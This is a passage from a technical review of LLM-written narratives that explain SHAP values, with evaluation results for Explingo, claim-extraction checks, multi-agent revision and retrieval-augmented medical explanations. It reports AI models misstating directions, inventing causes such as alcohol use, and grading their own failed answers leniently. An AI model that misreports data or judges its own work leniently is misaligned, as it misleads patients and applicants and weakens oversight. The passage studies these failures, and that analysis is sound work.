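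Zytek and colleagues added an instruction for each mistake. They told GPT-4o to accept missing information if everything in the narrative is correct, and to check the direction. They also had it list the narrative's features and compare each one with the SHAP values before giving a grade. The completeness prompt needed a similar step because GPT-4o often failed to notice missing features.

Explingo tested its accuracy prompt on 50 narratives with known grades. Thirty-four were accurate, though some of these were incomplete or had rounded values. Eight contained a wrong value and eight a wrong direction. The final prompt agreed with the human label on 48 of the 50, catching 15 of the 16 inaccurate narratives and passing 33 of the 34 accurate ones. Completeness grading, tested on a separate set of 50, also agreed with the human label on 48.

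The 96% is probably optimistic, because Zytek and colleagues kept adjusting each prompt until it reached at least 95% on these same narratives, and they report no test on new ones. The test also included only 16 inaccurate narratives, so missing one is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%. It did not cover assumptions, since the rubric only concerns values and directions and the Grader has nothing to check a reason against when a narrative adds one.

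### How the narratives scored

For the main experiment, Zytek and colleagues prepared nine sets of examples from four datasets, with different authors writing in different styles. Three sets are about house prices, and there are two each about students, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. They tried 13 prompts on 169 explanations, which made 2,197 narratives, and the Grader scored them all. These are the averages for six of the prompts, with each property on the 0-to-4 scale:

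| Hand-written examples | Bootstrapped examples | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.70 | 14.95 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

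A single hand-written example raises the total by almost three points, all of it in style and length. Accuracy drops from 4.00 to 3.29. Each accuracy grade is pass or fail, so the share of narratives that pass falls from 100% to about 82%. Zytek and colleagues call this "a small cost to correctness", but a lender could hardly send out letters written this way if the Grader is right that the other 18% are inaccurate.

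It may have been wrong. The paper gives no human grades for these narratives, and the failures cluster in a few of the example sets. The next table pools results from the two prompts with the highest totals, which used one hand-written example and either one or three bootstrapped ones.

| Example set | Accuracy | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 15.25 |
| House 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 15.75 |
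| House 3 | 4.00 | 3.69 | 15.49 |
| Student 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 15.56 |
| Student 2 | 3.84 | 3.92 | 15.64 |
| Mushroom 1 | 3.56 | 3.60 | 14.67 |
| Mushroom 2 | 1.76 | 2.64 | 12.31 |
| PDF 1 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 14.38 |
| PDF 2 | 0.00 | 3.04 | 10.83 |

The two tables are inconsistent. One of the nine sets scored zero for accuracy, so the average can't exceed 3.56, yet the paper reports 3.80 for both prompts. Weighting the sets by size hardly changes that maximum. The nine rows average 3.21 for accuracy and 14.4 for the total, which would put the prompts reported as best below every other prompt with bootstrapped examples. Zytek's thesis repeats both tables unchanged. Perhaps the overall averages for these two prompts left out the hardest sets. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the paper's finding that one hand-written and three bootstrapped examples work best is doubtful.

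The advantage of bootstrapping is smaller elsewhere. Adding bootstrapped examples to five hand-written ones raises accuracy from 3.11 to between 3.29 and 3.38. Some of this gain may come from how the examples were selected, since the Grader selected the bootstrapped examples and then graded the narratives that imitate them.

All the narratives for PDF 2 failed on accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that words such as "larger" caused the failures, because the Grader is given no information about how large these files usually are. The Narrator isn't given it either, so its use of "large" is unsupported even when true. The pilot's scale had a middle grade for misleading statements, which could have applied to such words. Explingo has no middle grade because "misleading" had proved too subjective for people or language models to grade consistently.

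Mushroom 2 is a clearer case of a Grader error. The narrative correctly presented having no odour (SHAP value +0.15) and broad gills (+0.06) as signs that the mushroom was poisonous, but the Grader failed it. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o's safety training makes it cautious about mushrooms.

The prompt suggests another explanation. It gives the Grader the SHAP values and the narrative, but not the sentence that states what the explained model predicts, so the Grader can't tell whether +0.15 points towards poisonous or edible. If GPT-4o relies on general knowledge instead, it probably assumes an odourless mushroom is safer and judges the narrative wrong. That would also explain why Mushroom 1 did much better, if its narratives mostly fit common expectations, as its sample about a foul odour does. One example isn't enough to confirm this, but adding the missing sentence to the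 prompt would be an easy test.

If general knowledge influences the grades, the Grader will tend to reject faithful narratives when the explained model has learned something surprising. A loan officer would then see fewer narratives about the decisions that most need explaining.

### Falling back to a chart

Zytek and colleagues propose the Grader as a safeguard. If a narrative's grade is too low, the application shows the usual SHAP chart instead. Writing and grading each narrative cost about 0.38 US cents in their experiments, so an application can afford to grade every one.

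The safeguard could work well if the Grader performed as it did on the 50 labelled narratives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 narratives contain an error. The Grader would let about 6 of them through and reject about 26 of the 900 accurate ones, so fewer than 1% of the displayed narratives would be wrong. If it missed 30% of the errors instead, just over 3% would be wrong. Rejecting an accurate narrative does limited harm because the chart still shows the correct SHAP values, but a user who can't read the chart would have no usable explanation. Users would never see a narrative for PDF 2.

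The threshold, a minimum total score that Zytek and colleagues leave to the user, needs to be chosen carefully. The weights are also adjustable. With the weights from their experiments, an inaccurate narrative can still score 12 out of 16 if it is complete, short and in the right style. With the basic prompt and no examples, every narrative got full marks for accuracy and completeness, but the average total was only 11.3 because the texts were long and didn't match the examples in style. A threshold of 11.5 would reject many of these accurate narratives and accept an inaccurate one that scored 12. Applications should therefore require a pass on accuracy as well as a minimum total.

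Neither the paper nor the thesis reports a trial of the safeguard, with or without readers. A trial would need to count how many wrong narratives get through and observe what people do when a chart replaces the usual text. MIT News describes the grade as a way for users to know whether to trust a narrative, but it can only help them judge whether the text matches the SHAP values, because the Grader receives no other information about the explained model.

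### GPT-4o as its own examiner

The Grader is the same GPT-4o that writes the narratives, given a different prompt, although the paper calls it independent. Zytek, quoted by MIT News, defends this by saying that a language model that makes a mistake in a task "often won't make a mistake when checking" it. That is plausible here, because comparing one sentence with one number is easier than writing a narrative in somebody else's style.

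Still, language models tend to grade their own work too leniently. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge answers against pass-or-fail criteria that a program can verify. On a coding benchmark, most of the models wrongly passed their own failed answers more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often. The effect was much weaker on an instruction-following test, and statistically clear for only two models. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

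A model may favour its own answers because they are better, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that many measurements of this bias ignore that possibility. Pombal and colleagues avoid the problem on these two benchmarks by looking only at answers that had objectively failed. Their study didn't include GPT-4o or narratives about SHAP values, so the size of the effect in Explingo is unknown. But Explingo also grades accuracy as pass or fail, and a careful rubric doesn't seem to rule the bias out.

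The 50 labelled narratives can't rule out leniency either, because their errors were deliberate and leniency would apply to the mistakes GPT-4o makes on its own. In the main experiment, Zytek and colleagues found grading mistakes by inspecting the sets with low grades. These mistakes were false alarms, which might suggest that the Grader is too strict. But a wrong narrative that the Grader passed would have received a high grade, so they would have had no reason to inspect it.

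Using another company's model as the Grader would be a simple improvement. A language model could also extract the figures and directions from the text, and software could then compare them by rule, as in the method of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. This would leave the model less to judge.

### Later work

The MIT group built the Narrator into Pyreal, its open-source library for making explanations easier to read. Zytek's February 2025 thesis adds no new experiment on narratives and still lists their effect on real decisions as future work. Zytek also plans to give the language model averages or fuller statistics, so that it can use words like "larger" correctly, and to have it add reasons for the explained model's behaviour. In her example, a house's construction in 1930 raises its price, and the narrative could attribute this to better building materials. Such reasons would be assumptions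 like those that the data scientists in the XAIstories survey complained about, and the current Grader cannot check them.

Other researchers have since used Explingo for comparison. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) found that its texts follow the examples too strictly to leave much room for a narrative. The designers partly wanted this, but it means that whoever writes the first few examples largely decides how every later explanation reads. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) criticizes Explingo for writing one narrative per case for all readers. A user could address this by writing separate examples for, say, loan officers and applicants, but the Grader would still only check that each text resembled its examples.

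Explingo also discards a failed narrative instead of repairing it. The later system by He and Martens sends the narrative back to the language model for revision, with a description of the errors.

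## Checking the text against the attribution table and correcting it

Explingo's Grader scores a narrative, but a low score doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published a method in December 2024 that identifies the faulty sentence by comparing the narrative with the SHAP table one feature at a time.

### From prose to a list of claims

A second language model, called the extractor, receives the narrative, a description of the dataset, and the names and meanings of the explained model's features. Its prompt contains no SHAP values, so it can't copy the correct answers. It returns four items for each feature it finds in the narrative:

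- **Rank:** the feature's place in the order of importance that the text implies, whatever its direction
- **Sign:** +1 if the text presents the feature as raising the score, −1 if it presents the feature as lowering it
- **Value:** the figure for that feature in this case, or a blank if the text gives no exact number
- **Assumption:** one sentence with the text's reason for the effect, or a blank if it gives none

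An ordinary program then checks the ranks, signs and values against the table. Each gets its own score (rank, sign or value agreement), which is the share of correct answers among those the text gives:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \phi} \delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*}}{n - n_\phi}$$

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the rank, sign or value extracted for feature j, and x<sub>j</sub>* is the correct one. The symbol δ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The narrative covers n features, and n<sub>φ</sub> is the number of blanks (φ), which count neither for nor against the narrative.

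Suppose these are the four most important features for a loan applicant:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $48,000 | +0.12 |
| Existing debt | $6,000 | −0.09 |
| Years in current job | 7 | +0.05 |
| Age | 41 | +0.02 |

The narrative reads:

> Her debt of $6,000 counted most and lowered the score. Her income of $58,000 came next and raised it. Seven years in the same job also helped, while her age counted slightly against her.

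The comparison comes out as follows:

| Feature | Rank in the text | Sign in the text | Value in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 (wrong) | +1 (right) | 58,000 (wrong) |
| Existing debt | 1 (wrong) | −1 (right) | 6,000 (right) |
| Years in current job | 3 (right) | +1 (right) | 7 (right) |
| Age | 4 (right) | −1 (wrong) | blank |

Rank agreement is 2/4 = 0.50, sign agreement is 3/4 = 0.75 and value agreement is 2/3 = 0.67. Swapping two neighbouring features counts as two rank errors, so rank agreement can overstate how inaccurate the text is. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues don't penalise blank values, to avoid pushing the writer to fill the prose with figures.

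### How far to trust the extractor

The researchers used GPT-4o as the extractor and tested it on narratives about three random forests, which predicted school results, football awards and credit risk. In one test, they shuffled the SHAP values among the four features before GPT-4o wrote each of 60 narratives. The method flagged all 60 as inconsistent with the true table.

In the other test, members of the research team wrote 60 narratives from correct tables. The method flagged eight. Seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to give a rank or direction, and one was a false alarm. The researchers assumed the 52 unflagged narratives were correct, so the method wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct narratives.

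The shuffled tables were an easy test. Shuffling moves at least two features, so a narrative that follows the shuffled table has at least two wrong ranks, and one mismatch was enough to flag it. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the extractor misses one reversed sign in an otherwise correct text. Even for narratives with several errors, flagging 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%.

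Later papers rely heavily on this result. He and Martens cite it when they leave missed errors out of their analysis, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* cites it for the claim that misses never occurred. The second paper also reports a manual check of its own extractor, Grok 4.20, which made no errors on 94 of 100 sampled narratives. Of the six errors, three were wrong values and only one was a wrong sign.

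Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then scored narratives written by four language models and by the human writers. Each cell gives the lowest and highest average from four runs on the same 60 cases.

| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4–97.5% | 98.3–98.7% | 96.2–98.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9–90.8% | 98.3–98.8% | 98.2–98.4% |
| Mistral Large | 83.8–86.7% | 98.3–99.6% | 98.1–98.9% |
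| Llama 3 70B | 82.0–82.9% | 96.2% | 99.4–100% |
| Human writers | 93.6–96.6% | 97.1–97.5% | 93.3–95.4% |

The language models got directions right about as often as the researchers did, and figures slightly more often. Even with 98% sign agreement, up to 8% of narratives covering four features misstate a direction, because two wrong signs per 100 features amount to eight per 100 narratives.

These scores also depend on the prompt, which included instructions to make each feature's rank and direction clear. With a shorter prompt that had the same data but fewer instructions, sign agreement dropped for all four models, in the worst case from 95.8% to 76.8%.

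### Reversing the table before the model writes

To see how faulty narratives would score, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues altered the SHAP tables before generation and compared the resulting narratives with the original tables. They reversed the order of the four features and gave each one the opposite sign, but left the sizes of the SHAP values in place. For the loan applicant above, the altered table would be:

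| Feature | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | −0.12 |
| Years in current job | 7 | −0.09 |
| Existing debt | $6,000 | +0.05 |
| Income | $48,000 | −0.02 |

A narrative that follows this table gets every sign wrong compared with the original. The models misreported up to about 4% of signs under normal conditions, so the researchers expected about 4% to match the original by mistake.

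The text restored the original direction for 29–31% of features with GPT-4o, 31% with Llama, 24–27% with Claude and 15–18% with Mistral. Rank agreement with the original table stayed between 1% and 6%, so the models kept the reversed order of importance almost entirely. Value agreement was as high as before because the researchers hadn't altered the values.

They hypothesize that a sufficiently unreasonable table makes a language model depart from its task and write something more plausible. On the football data, for example, an altered table could imply that scoring five goals hurts a team's chances of an award. The difference between ranks and signs fits this hypothesis, since a table in which age matters more than income for a loan is odd but hardly absurd.

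The researchers looked for further evidence in the 320 altered narratives about students (20 students, four models, four runs) and counted how often each feature's sign was restored. The sign for the number of classes a student had previously failed was restored at the highest rate. This also fits, because it is hard to think why past failures would help a student pass.

The researchers point out that the direction of these corrections is much weaker evidence. A student with more failures than average usually has a negative SHAP value for failures, which the alteration makes positive. Any departure from the altered table, even a random slip, then makes the text agree with common sense again. Only the differences in rate between features can support the hypothesis.

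The extractor may also have restored some of the signs itself. GPT-4o has presumably learned that failures are bad for students, so it could record a minus sign for an awkward sentence that says they help. The validation couldn't detect this because it only checked that each altered narrative had at least one mismatch.

The credit data also suggest that implausibility isn't the whole explanation. Some of the real SHAP values in this dataset already run against common sense, so reversing them should produce more believable rows and fewer restorations. But the restoration rates were 21–40%, and each model's rate was above its average over the three datasets. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since most credit features may still look odd when reversed.

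### Training knowledge against the prompt

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues liken the restored signs to the known problem of a language model relying on what it learned in training instead of a text that contradicts it. Earlier experiments differ on how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored the contradicting text about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that they followed it about 96% of the time.

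In the preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, independent researcher Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes such disagreements to differences in set-up. He gave five models a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film, and then asked about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had first given their own answer, these figures fell to 85% and 84%, and the models resisted the false statement more on well-known subjects. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models followed the statement in only 6–71% of cases.

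None of these tests involved SHAP tables. But a narrative prompt combines the two kinds of instruction, because it contains a table to report and a request for reasons, which have to come from general knowledge. The request for reasons may be why a model overrides the table. Repeating the altered-table experiment without that request would test this directly.

### Errors on unaltered tables

Real SHAP tables rarely have every sign reversed, so the restoration rates don't apply to normal use. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* mainly compares social groups, but its figures are more relevant. In that study, a random forest had classified 400 people from four datasets unfavourably, and five language models explained each decision from the three most important features.

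| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative attributed the unfavourable decision partly to a feature that had helped the person. The paper calls statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP table "plausible falsehoods". The two smallest models misdescribed more than half of the favourable features in this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3%. Choosing a stronger model therefore prevents most of these errors.

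Some of the errors fit the common-sense hypothesis. In the data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

Other errors have a different cause. In the student data, the researchers assigned remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, so the table often contained little evidence for the decision. In a third of the cases, all three features in the prompt pointed towards passing. Ministral and Mistral Large then described strengths as risks, and their explanations for students who had never failed a class mentioned past challenges. Since common sense wouldn't suggest that a clean record is a risk, the models seem to have invented a problem because they were prompted to explain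 an unfavourable outcome.

The same pressure could partly explain the altered-table result. The researchers describe changing only the order and the signs, so the prompt presumably still contained the original predicted probability. A high probability would then have appeared beside mostly negative SHAP values, and restoring some signs would have made the narrative agree with the prediction. Changing the stated probability to match the altered signs would distinguish this explanation from the one about common sense.

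### Perplexity and similarity to human texts

The extractor also records each assumption, but the SHAP table has no entry to compare it with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried a measure called *perplexity*, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability p<sub>i</sub>, based on the tokens before it. For a sentence of N tokens:

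$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. With Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The researchers hoped that unreasonable assumptions would also have higher perplexity. They measured each assumption on its own because an odd table can make an odd reason seem appropriate within the narrative.

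In a small test, the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions from narratives by hand to make each less reasonable. Perplexity rose, as it should, for 42 of them and fell slightly for the other five.

In the altered-table experiment, the models had to write assumptions justifying effects that made little sense, so the perplexity of those assumptions should also have risen. Instead, it fell by 12 to 18 points for Llama 3 70B and by 4 to 16 for Mistral. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no consistent change. A filter for high perplexity would therefore have rated Llama's and Mistral's strained assumptions as more reasonable than their ordinary ones.

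The probable reason is that the rewritten sentences mostly reversed a sensible claim, while a language model produces the best available justification. Asked why goals hurt a team's chances of an award, it might write that a team with an early lead often defends for the rest of the match. This is a poor reason, but nothing in the sentence is unexpected. Perplexity also depends on spelling and phrasing. Under normal conditions, average perplexity ranged from 74 to 103 depending on the writer, a wider spread than the changes caused by reversing the table.

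In a pilot, He and Martens tried perplexity, found negligible differences between first drafts and revised narratives, and dropped it. Even a reliable measure of this kind would only test whether a reason is familiar, not whether it is true of the model being explained.

The other automated check measured how similar each narrative was to the human version for the same case, using an embedding model that turns text into a list of numbers. For 42 of 60 cases, the human version was closer to the matching GPT-4o narrative than to the other 59, so the method is good at recognising the subject. But it barely detects wrong directions. Average similarity was about 0.92 to 0.93 out of 1, and reversing the whole table lowered it by about 0.01 at most, because nearly all the keywords stayed the same even when most of the directions were wrong.

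### Sending errors back to the writer

He and Martens use the extraction method during writing, so that a language model can revise a narrative before anyone reads it. They divide the work among *agents*, each with its own task and instructions:

- The *Narrator* writes the narrative and revises it.
- The *Evaluator* extracts the ranks, signs and values, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. Its report names the error (for example, a wrong value for savings) but doesn't give the correct figure.
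- The *Critic* adds the correction and tells the Narrator which sentence to move, which effect to reverse or which figure to replace. In one version, a language model summarises these instructions. A rule-based version passes them on unchanged.
- The *Coherence Agent* looks for awkward transitions and faulty logic and proposes edits.

The experiments tested five combinations of agents and five language models, all on the same 100 narratives, 20 each about students, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. An older DeepSeek model had written four sets of narratives, and He and Martens used the worst set to leave room for improvement. About 30 of its narratives contained at least one error, usually in the ranks.

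The Narrator could revise each narrative up to twice. Without the Coherence Agent, revision stopped as soon as the Evaluator found no errors. The table shows how many narratives out of 100 still had a reported error at the end.

| Language model | Evaluator only | With Critic | With rule-based Critic | With Critic and Coherence Agent | With rule-based Critic and Coherence Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
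| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

Claude and GPT-5 did well with only the Evaluator's report, since the SHAP table was still in the prompt and they could look up the correct entry. The other three models needed the Critic's instructions. With the Evaluator alone, 14 of DeepSeek's narratives still had errors, and in ten of these the feedback was too vague. The rule-based Critic worked about as well as the one that uses a language model, so there is little reason to use the latter.

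The Coherence Agent undid most of the improvement, and Mistral ended with more faulty narratives than it started with. This agent's prompt includes the narrative but not the SHAP table, and its edits often change the order of the features. In one credit narrative, it proposed moving a negative factor to group the positive ones. This would read better, but the sentences would no longer follow the order of importance. These designs also kept revising narratives that were already correct. Saving the last version that passed the Evaluator would be a simple protection against both problems.

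The revisions also corrected most cases in which the writer had replaced a surprising effect with a plausible one. One first draft described a student's lack of family support as a disadvantage, the same error that GPT-4 made in the XAIstories survey. After the revisions, no errors of this type remained with Claude, and one remained with DeepSeek. The models can therefore report a counterintuitive effect when the feedback identifies which sign is wrong.

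The best figures for current models without any correction come from a test in which each of the five wrote its own first drafts. Sign agreement ranged from 0.92 for Llama to 0.98 for Claude and GPT-5, and two revisions with the rule-based Critic raised the range to 0.98–1.00. DeepSeek had no real errors left, since the only one still reported was a false alarm. Results were weaker for narratives with eight features, where rank agreement after two revisions was still only 0.80–0.83 for Llama, Mistral and GPT-5.

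Cost is unlikely to prevent anyone from using the method. Running all five designs on 100 cases cost €10.70 with Claude and €0.60 with DeepSeek, or at most about two cents per narrative.

### The remaining errors

He and Martens also ran the rule-based design with up to nine revisions, but most models stopped improving after two. Across the five models, 27 of 500 narratives still had a reported error. They inspected these manually and attributed 23 to extraction mistakes, so those texts were arguably correct, and the other four to confusing feedback.

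In many of the disputed cases, the ranks depend on small differences in wording. In a football narrative, possession "only slightly" improved a team's chances and the number of attempts at goal gave a "minor" boost. The features appear in the correct order, but a slight improvement is not clearly larger than a minor boost. Given only the Evaluator's report, Claude rewrote the text to call them the second and third most important factors. This makes the ranks clear to the extractor, though readers may find such a list less pleasant.

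Sometimes the Critic can't resolve the conflict. One student narrative put its four features in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically", so the Evaluator reported a rank error. The Critic's instructions were to put the features in the order they were already in and change nothing else. The Narrator returned the same text each time.

He and Martens tried to reduce extraction mistakes by having all five models extract the claims and vote. This lowered the number of reported errors in every design for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but in none for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the best extractor on the difficult cases, so the weaker models sometimes outvoted its correct answers.

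In the main experiment, the same language model writes the narrative, extracts its claims and provides the final score, which weakens the evidence for the reported gains. Revision ends when the Evaluator finds no errors, so a narrative counts as faithful if the Evaluator misses the errors that remain. Each additional round is another opportunity for a miss, and manual inspection of flagged narratives can't reveal these misses. He and Martens didn't check the narratives that passed because they considered such misses rare, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the easy test with shuffled tables. A separate extractor that takes no part in the revisions, together with a manual check of some passed narratives, would give a more reliable result.

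Scores from different extractors aren't interchangeable. Every experiment started with the same 100 narratives, but their average rank agreement ranged from 0.847 to 0.922 depending on the model and the run. Small differences in rank agreement between studies therefore mean little.

The two papers also treat missing values differently. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ignore them, while He and Martens count them as correct. The loan narrative from the start of this section would score 0.67 for value agreement under the first formula and 0.75 under the second, which gives a text without any figures a perfect 1.00.

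### Faults that pass every comparison

Omitting a feature can raise a narrative's score. If the loan narrative left out the applicant's age, the sentence with the reversed sign would disappear and sign agreement would rise from 0.75 to 1.00. Omitting a more important feature affects the score because the features after it all move up a rank, but the report then flags the wrong features. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* therefore measures completeness separately. Narratives from the five models included between 94.3% and 99.9% of the top three features, so omissions are uncommon when the prompt lists only three.

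Invented factors can also go unnoticed, because the 2024 method drops any extracted feature that the explained model doesn't use. Some narratives in the same paper told students that poor health could affect their performance, even though the prompt said the model had not used health. Such a narrative could still get perfect scores for rank, sign and value.

Tone is hard to measure. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* counts positive and negative words from a fixed list and divides the difference by the total. By this measure, the narratives from all five models were positive on average, even though every narrative explained an unfavourable decision. The credit narratives scored lowest, apparently because "risk" counts as a negative word and appears in the name of the predicted outcome. The score depends heavily on such vocabulary and can't show whether a rejected applicant would find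 a narrative kind or misleadingly cheerful.

The comparisons also ignore causal wording. Three sentences about the loan applicant illustrate this:

- Her debt of $6,000 lowered the score.
- Her debt of $6,000 makes her less likely to repay the loan.
- Her debt of $6,000 lowered the score, and she would be approved if she paid it off.

The extractor would return the same rank, sign and value for all three, but only the first restates the SHAP table. The second is a claim about the applicant's future behaviour, and the third is a promise of a result that nobody has computed. None of the comparisons can detect errors in the SHAP values themselves.

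Unsupported assumptions also pass, because the Evaluator's prompt still asks for the assumption behind each feature but no later step checks it. Correcting a sign can make the problem worse, because the narrative then has to include a reason for an effect that seems to make no sense. In one case, a student's perfect attendance counted against passing, and the draft suggested that it "may signal other unmeasured factors". The Coherence Agent proposed the firmer "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The sign is correct, but the model being explained has no access to unmeasured factors, and the edit turned a guess into a statement about how the model works.

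## Added context: domain knowledge, retrieval and differences between social groups

A narrative restates an explanation if a reader could trace every statement in it to the SHAP table. It extends the explanation if it adds anything else, such as a unit, an average for comparison, a medical threshold or a reason a feature might matter.

Many readers need some added context to understand an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value is, and another participant asked for normal ranges next to the values. Most participants found the charts intuitive after a short explanation, but patients and loan applicants rarely have anyone to explain such charts to them.

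Some designers put this context in the prompt, so that the language model has less to make up.

### One sentence about a liver patient

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, describe a software package that adds context to SHAP charts. In their example, the explained model gives a patient a 0.76 probability of liver disease. GPT-4o's narrative covers GGT, an enzyme related to the bile ducts, in a single sentence. In short, it states that a GGT level of 392.2 pushes the prediction towards liver disease (+0.20) and indicates potential liver or bile duct problems, possibly due to alcohol use. The parts of this sentence have very different support:

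| Part of the sentence | Support |
|---|---|
| The GGT level pushes the prediction towards liver disease, by +0.20 | The patient's data and the SHAP value |
| A high GGT level can indicate liver or bile duct problems | A medical reference, if the system retrieves one |
| The cause may be alcohol use | None, because no feature records drinking |

The data came from blood donors and people with hepatitis C, so a virus is a more likely cause than alcohol. A patient who reads the sentence could easily believe that the computer has detected a drinking problem. Checking the ranks, signs and values would not reveal any error in the sentence.

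ContextualSHAP gets its domain context from the developer, not from retrieved medical references. The developer can supply readable feature names, feature descriptions and background on the task, and can choose the language and the type of reader (general or expert). The package also gives GPT-4o a "guard prompt" stating that a prediction isn't a diagnosis and defining the symbols in the chart. ChatGPT had earlier confused the patient's prediction with the average prediction. The guard prompt didn't prevent the remark about alcohol.

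Seven people rated how understandable they found three versions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | SHAP chart only | Chart with ordinary ChatGPT text | Chart with ContextualSHAP text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Adding any text helped laypeople more than adding context to that text. Even with context, they rated its relevance to their own knowledge at only 2.6. The doctors saw little difference between the texts with and without context, and wanted both to be short. Dwiyanti and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and they did not test whether participants had understood the prediction correctly.

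### NEURON: retrieved knowledge and patient notes

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the language model writes. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to predictions of whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital.

They trained four types of model on 18 features, including age, laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours. They also added information from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that arranges terms in a hierarchy. For each admission, a program counted the SNOMED categories and summarised the patient's codes in 32 numbers. The AUC of the explained models rose modestly, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

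NEURON then produces a narrative in four steps:

1. A program ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values and takes each direction from the sign. It merges the 32 SNOMED numbers into one item, since nobody could describe them individually.
2. It adds entries from a knowledge base that the researchers compiled from medical literature. For each of the 18 features, this gives the usual direction of risk, typical thresholds and a brief interpretation.
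3. It retrieves SNOMED terms and clinical notes that belong to the patient's stay.
4. Ordinary code drafts the sections on the SHAP values and the patient's measurements. A language model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, receives all this material and writes the final text, which ends with an integrated interpretation. The prompt forbids any mention of SHAP.

In the sample interpretation, low oxygen saturation indicates a serious lack of oxygen, "likely due to pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs). The knowledge base supports calling a saturation of 91% or less seriously low. The mention of edema may come from the patient's notes or from Qwen's general knowledge, and a reader can't tell which. The notes weren't among the explained model's inputs, so a fact from them can be true of the patient without being a reason for the prediction.

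The thresholds have a similar limitation. The knowledge base uses a threshold of 3.0 for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, based on a study of bleeding in elderly Japanese patients taking warfarin. In NEURON's data, patients' highest INR averaged 2.21 among those who died and 1.78 among survivors. The model being explained could well treat 2.2 as a sign of danger, even though it is below the knowledge base's threshold. The urine threshold is in millilitres per kilogram per hour, but body weight isn't one of the 18 features. Retrieval can therefore supply a correct medical fact that doesn't fit the prediction it is supposed to explain.

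### How NEURON computes coverage

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure completeness partly by the share of total SHAP magnitude that belongs to features in the text:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T \cap M} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}$$

Here φ<sub>j</sub> is the SHAP value of feature j, M is the set of features that the narrative mentions, and T is the set of top features. T excludes the 32 SNOMED numbers and any feature with a SHAP value smaller than 0.01 in size. Suppose a patient has these values:

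| Feature | SHAP value | In the narrative? |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | +0.12 | Yes |
| Urine output | +0.08 | Yes |
| Oxygen saturation | +0.05 | Yes |
| Heart rate | −0.03 | No |
| Age | +0.02 | Yes |
| The 32 SNOMED numbers, merged | +0.10 | Excluded from T |

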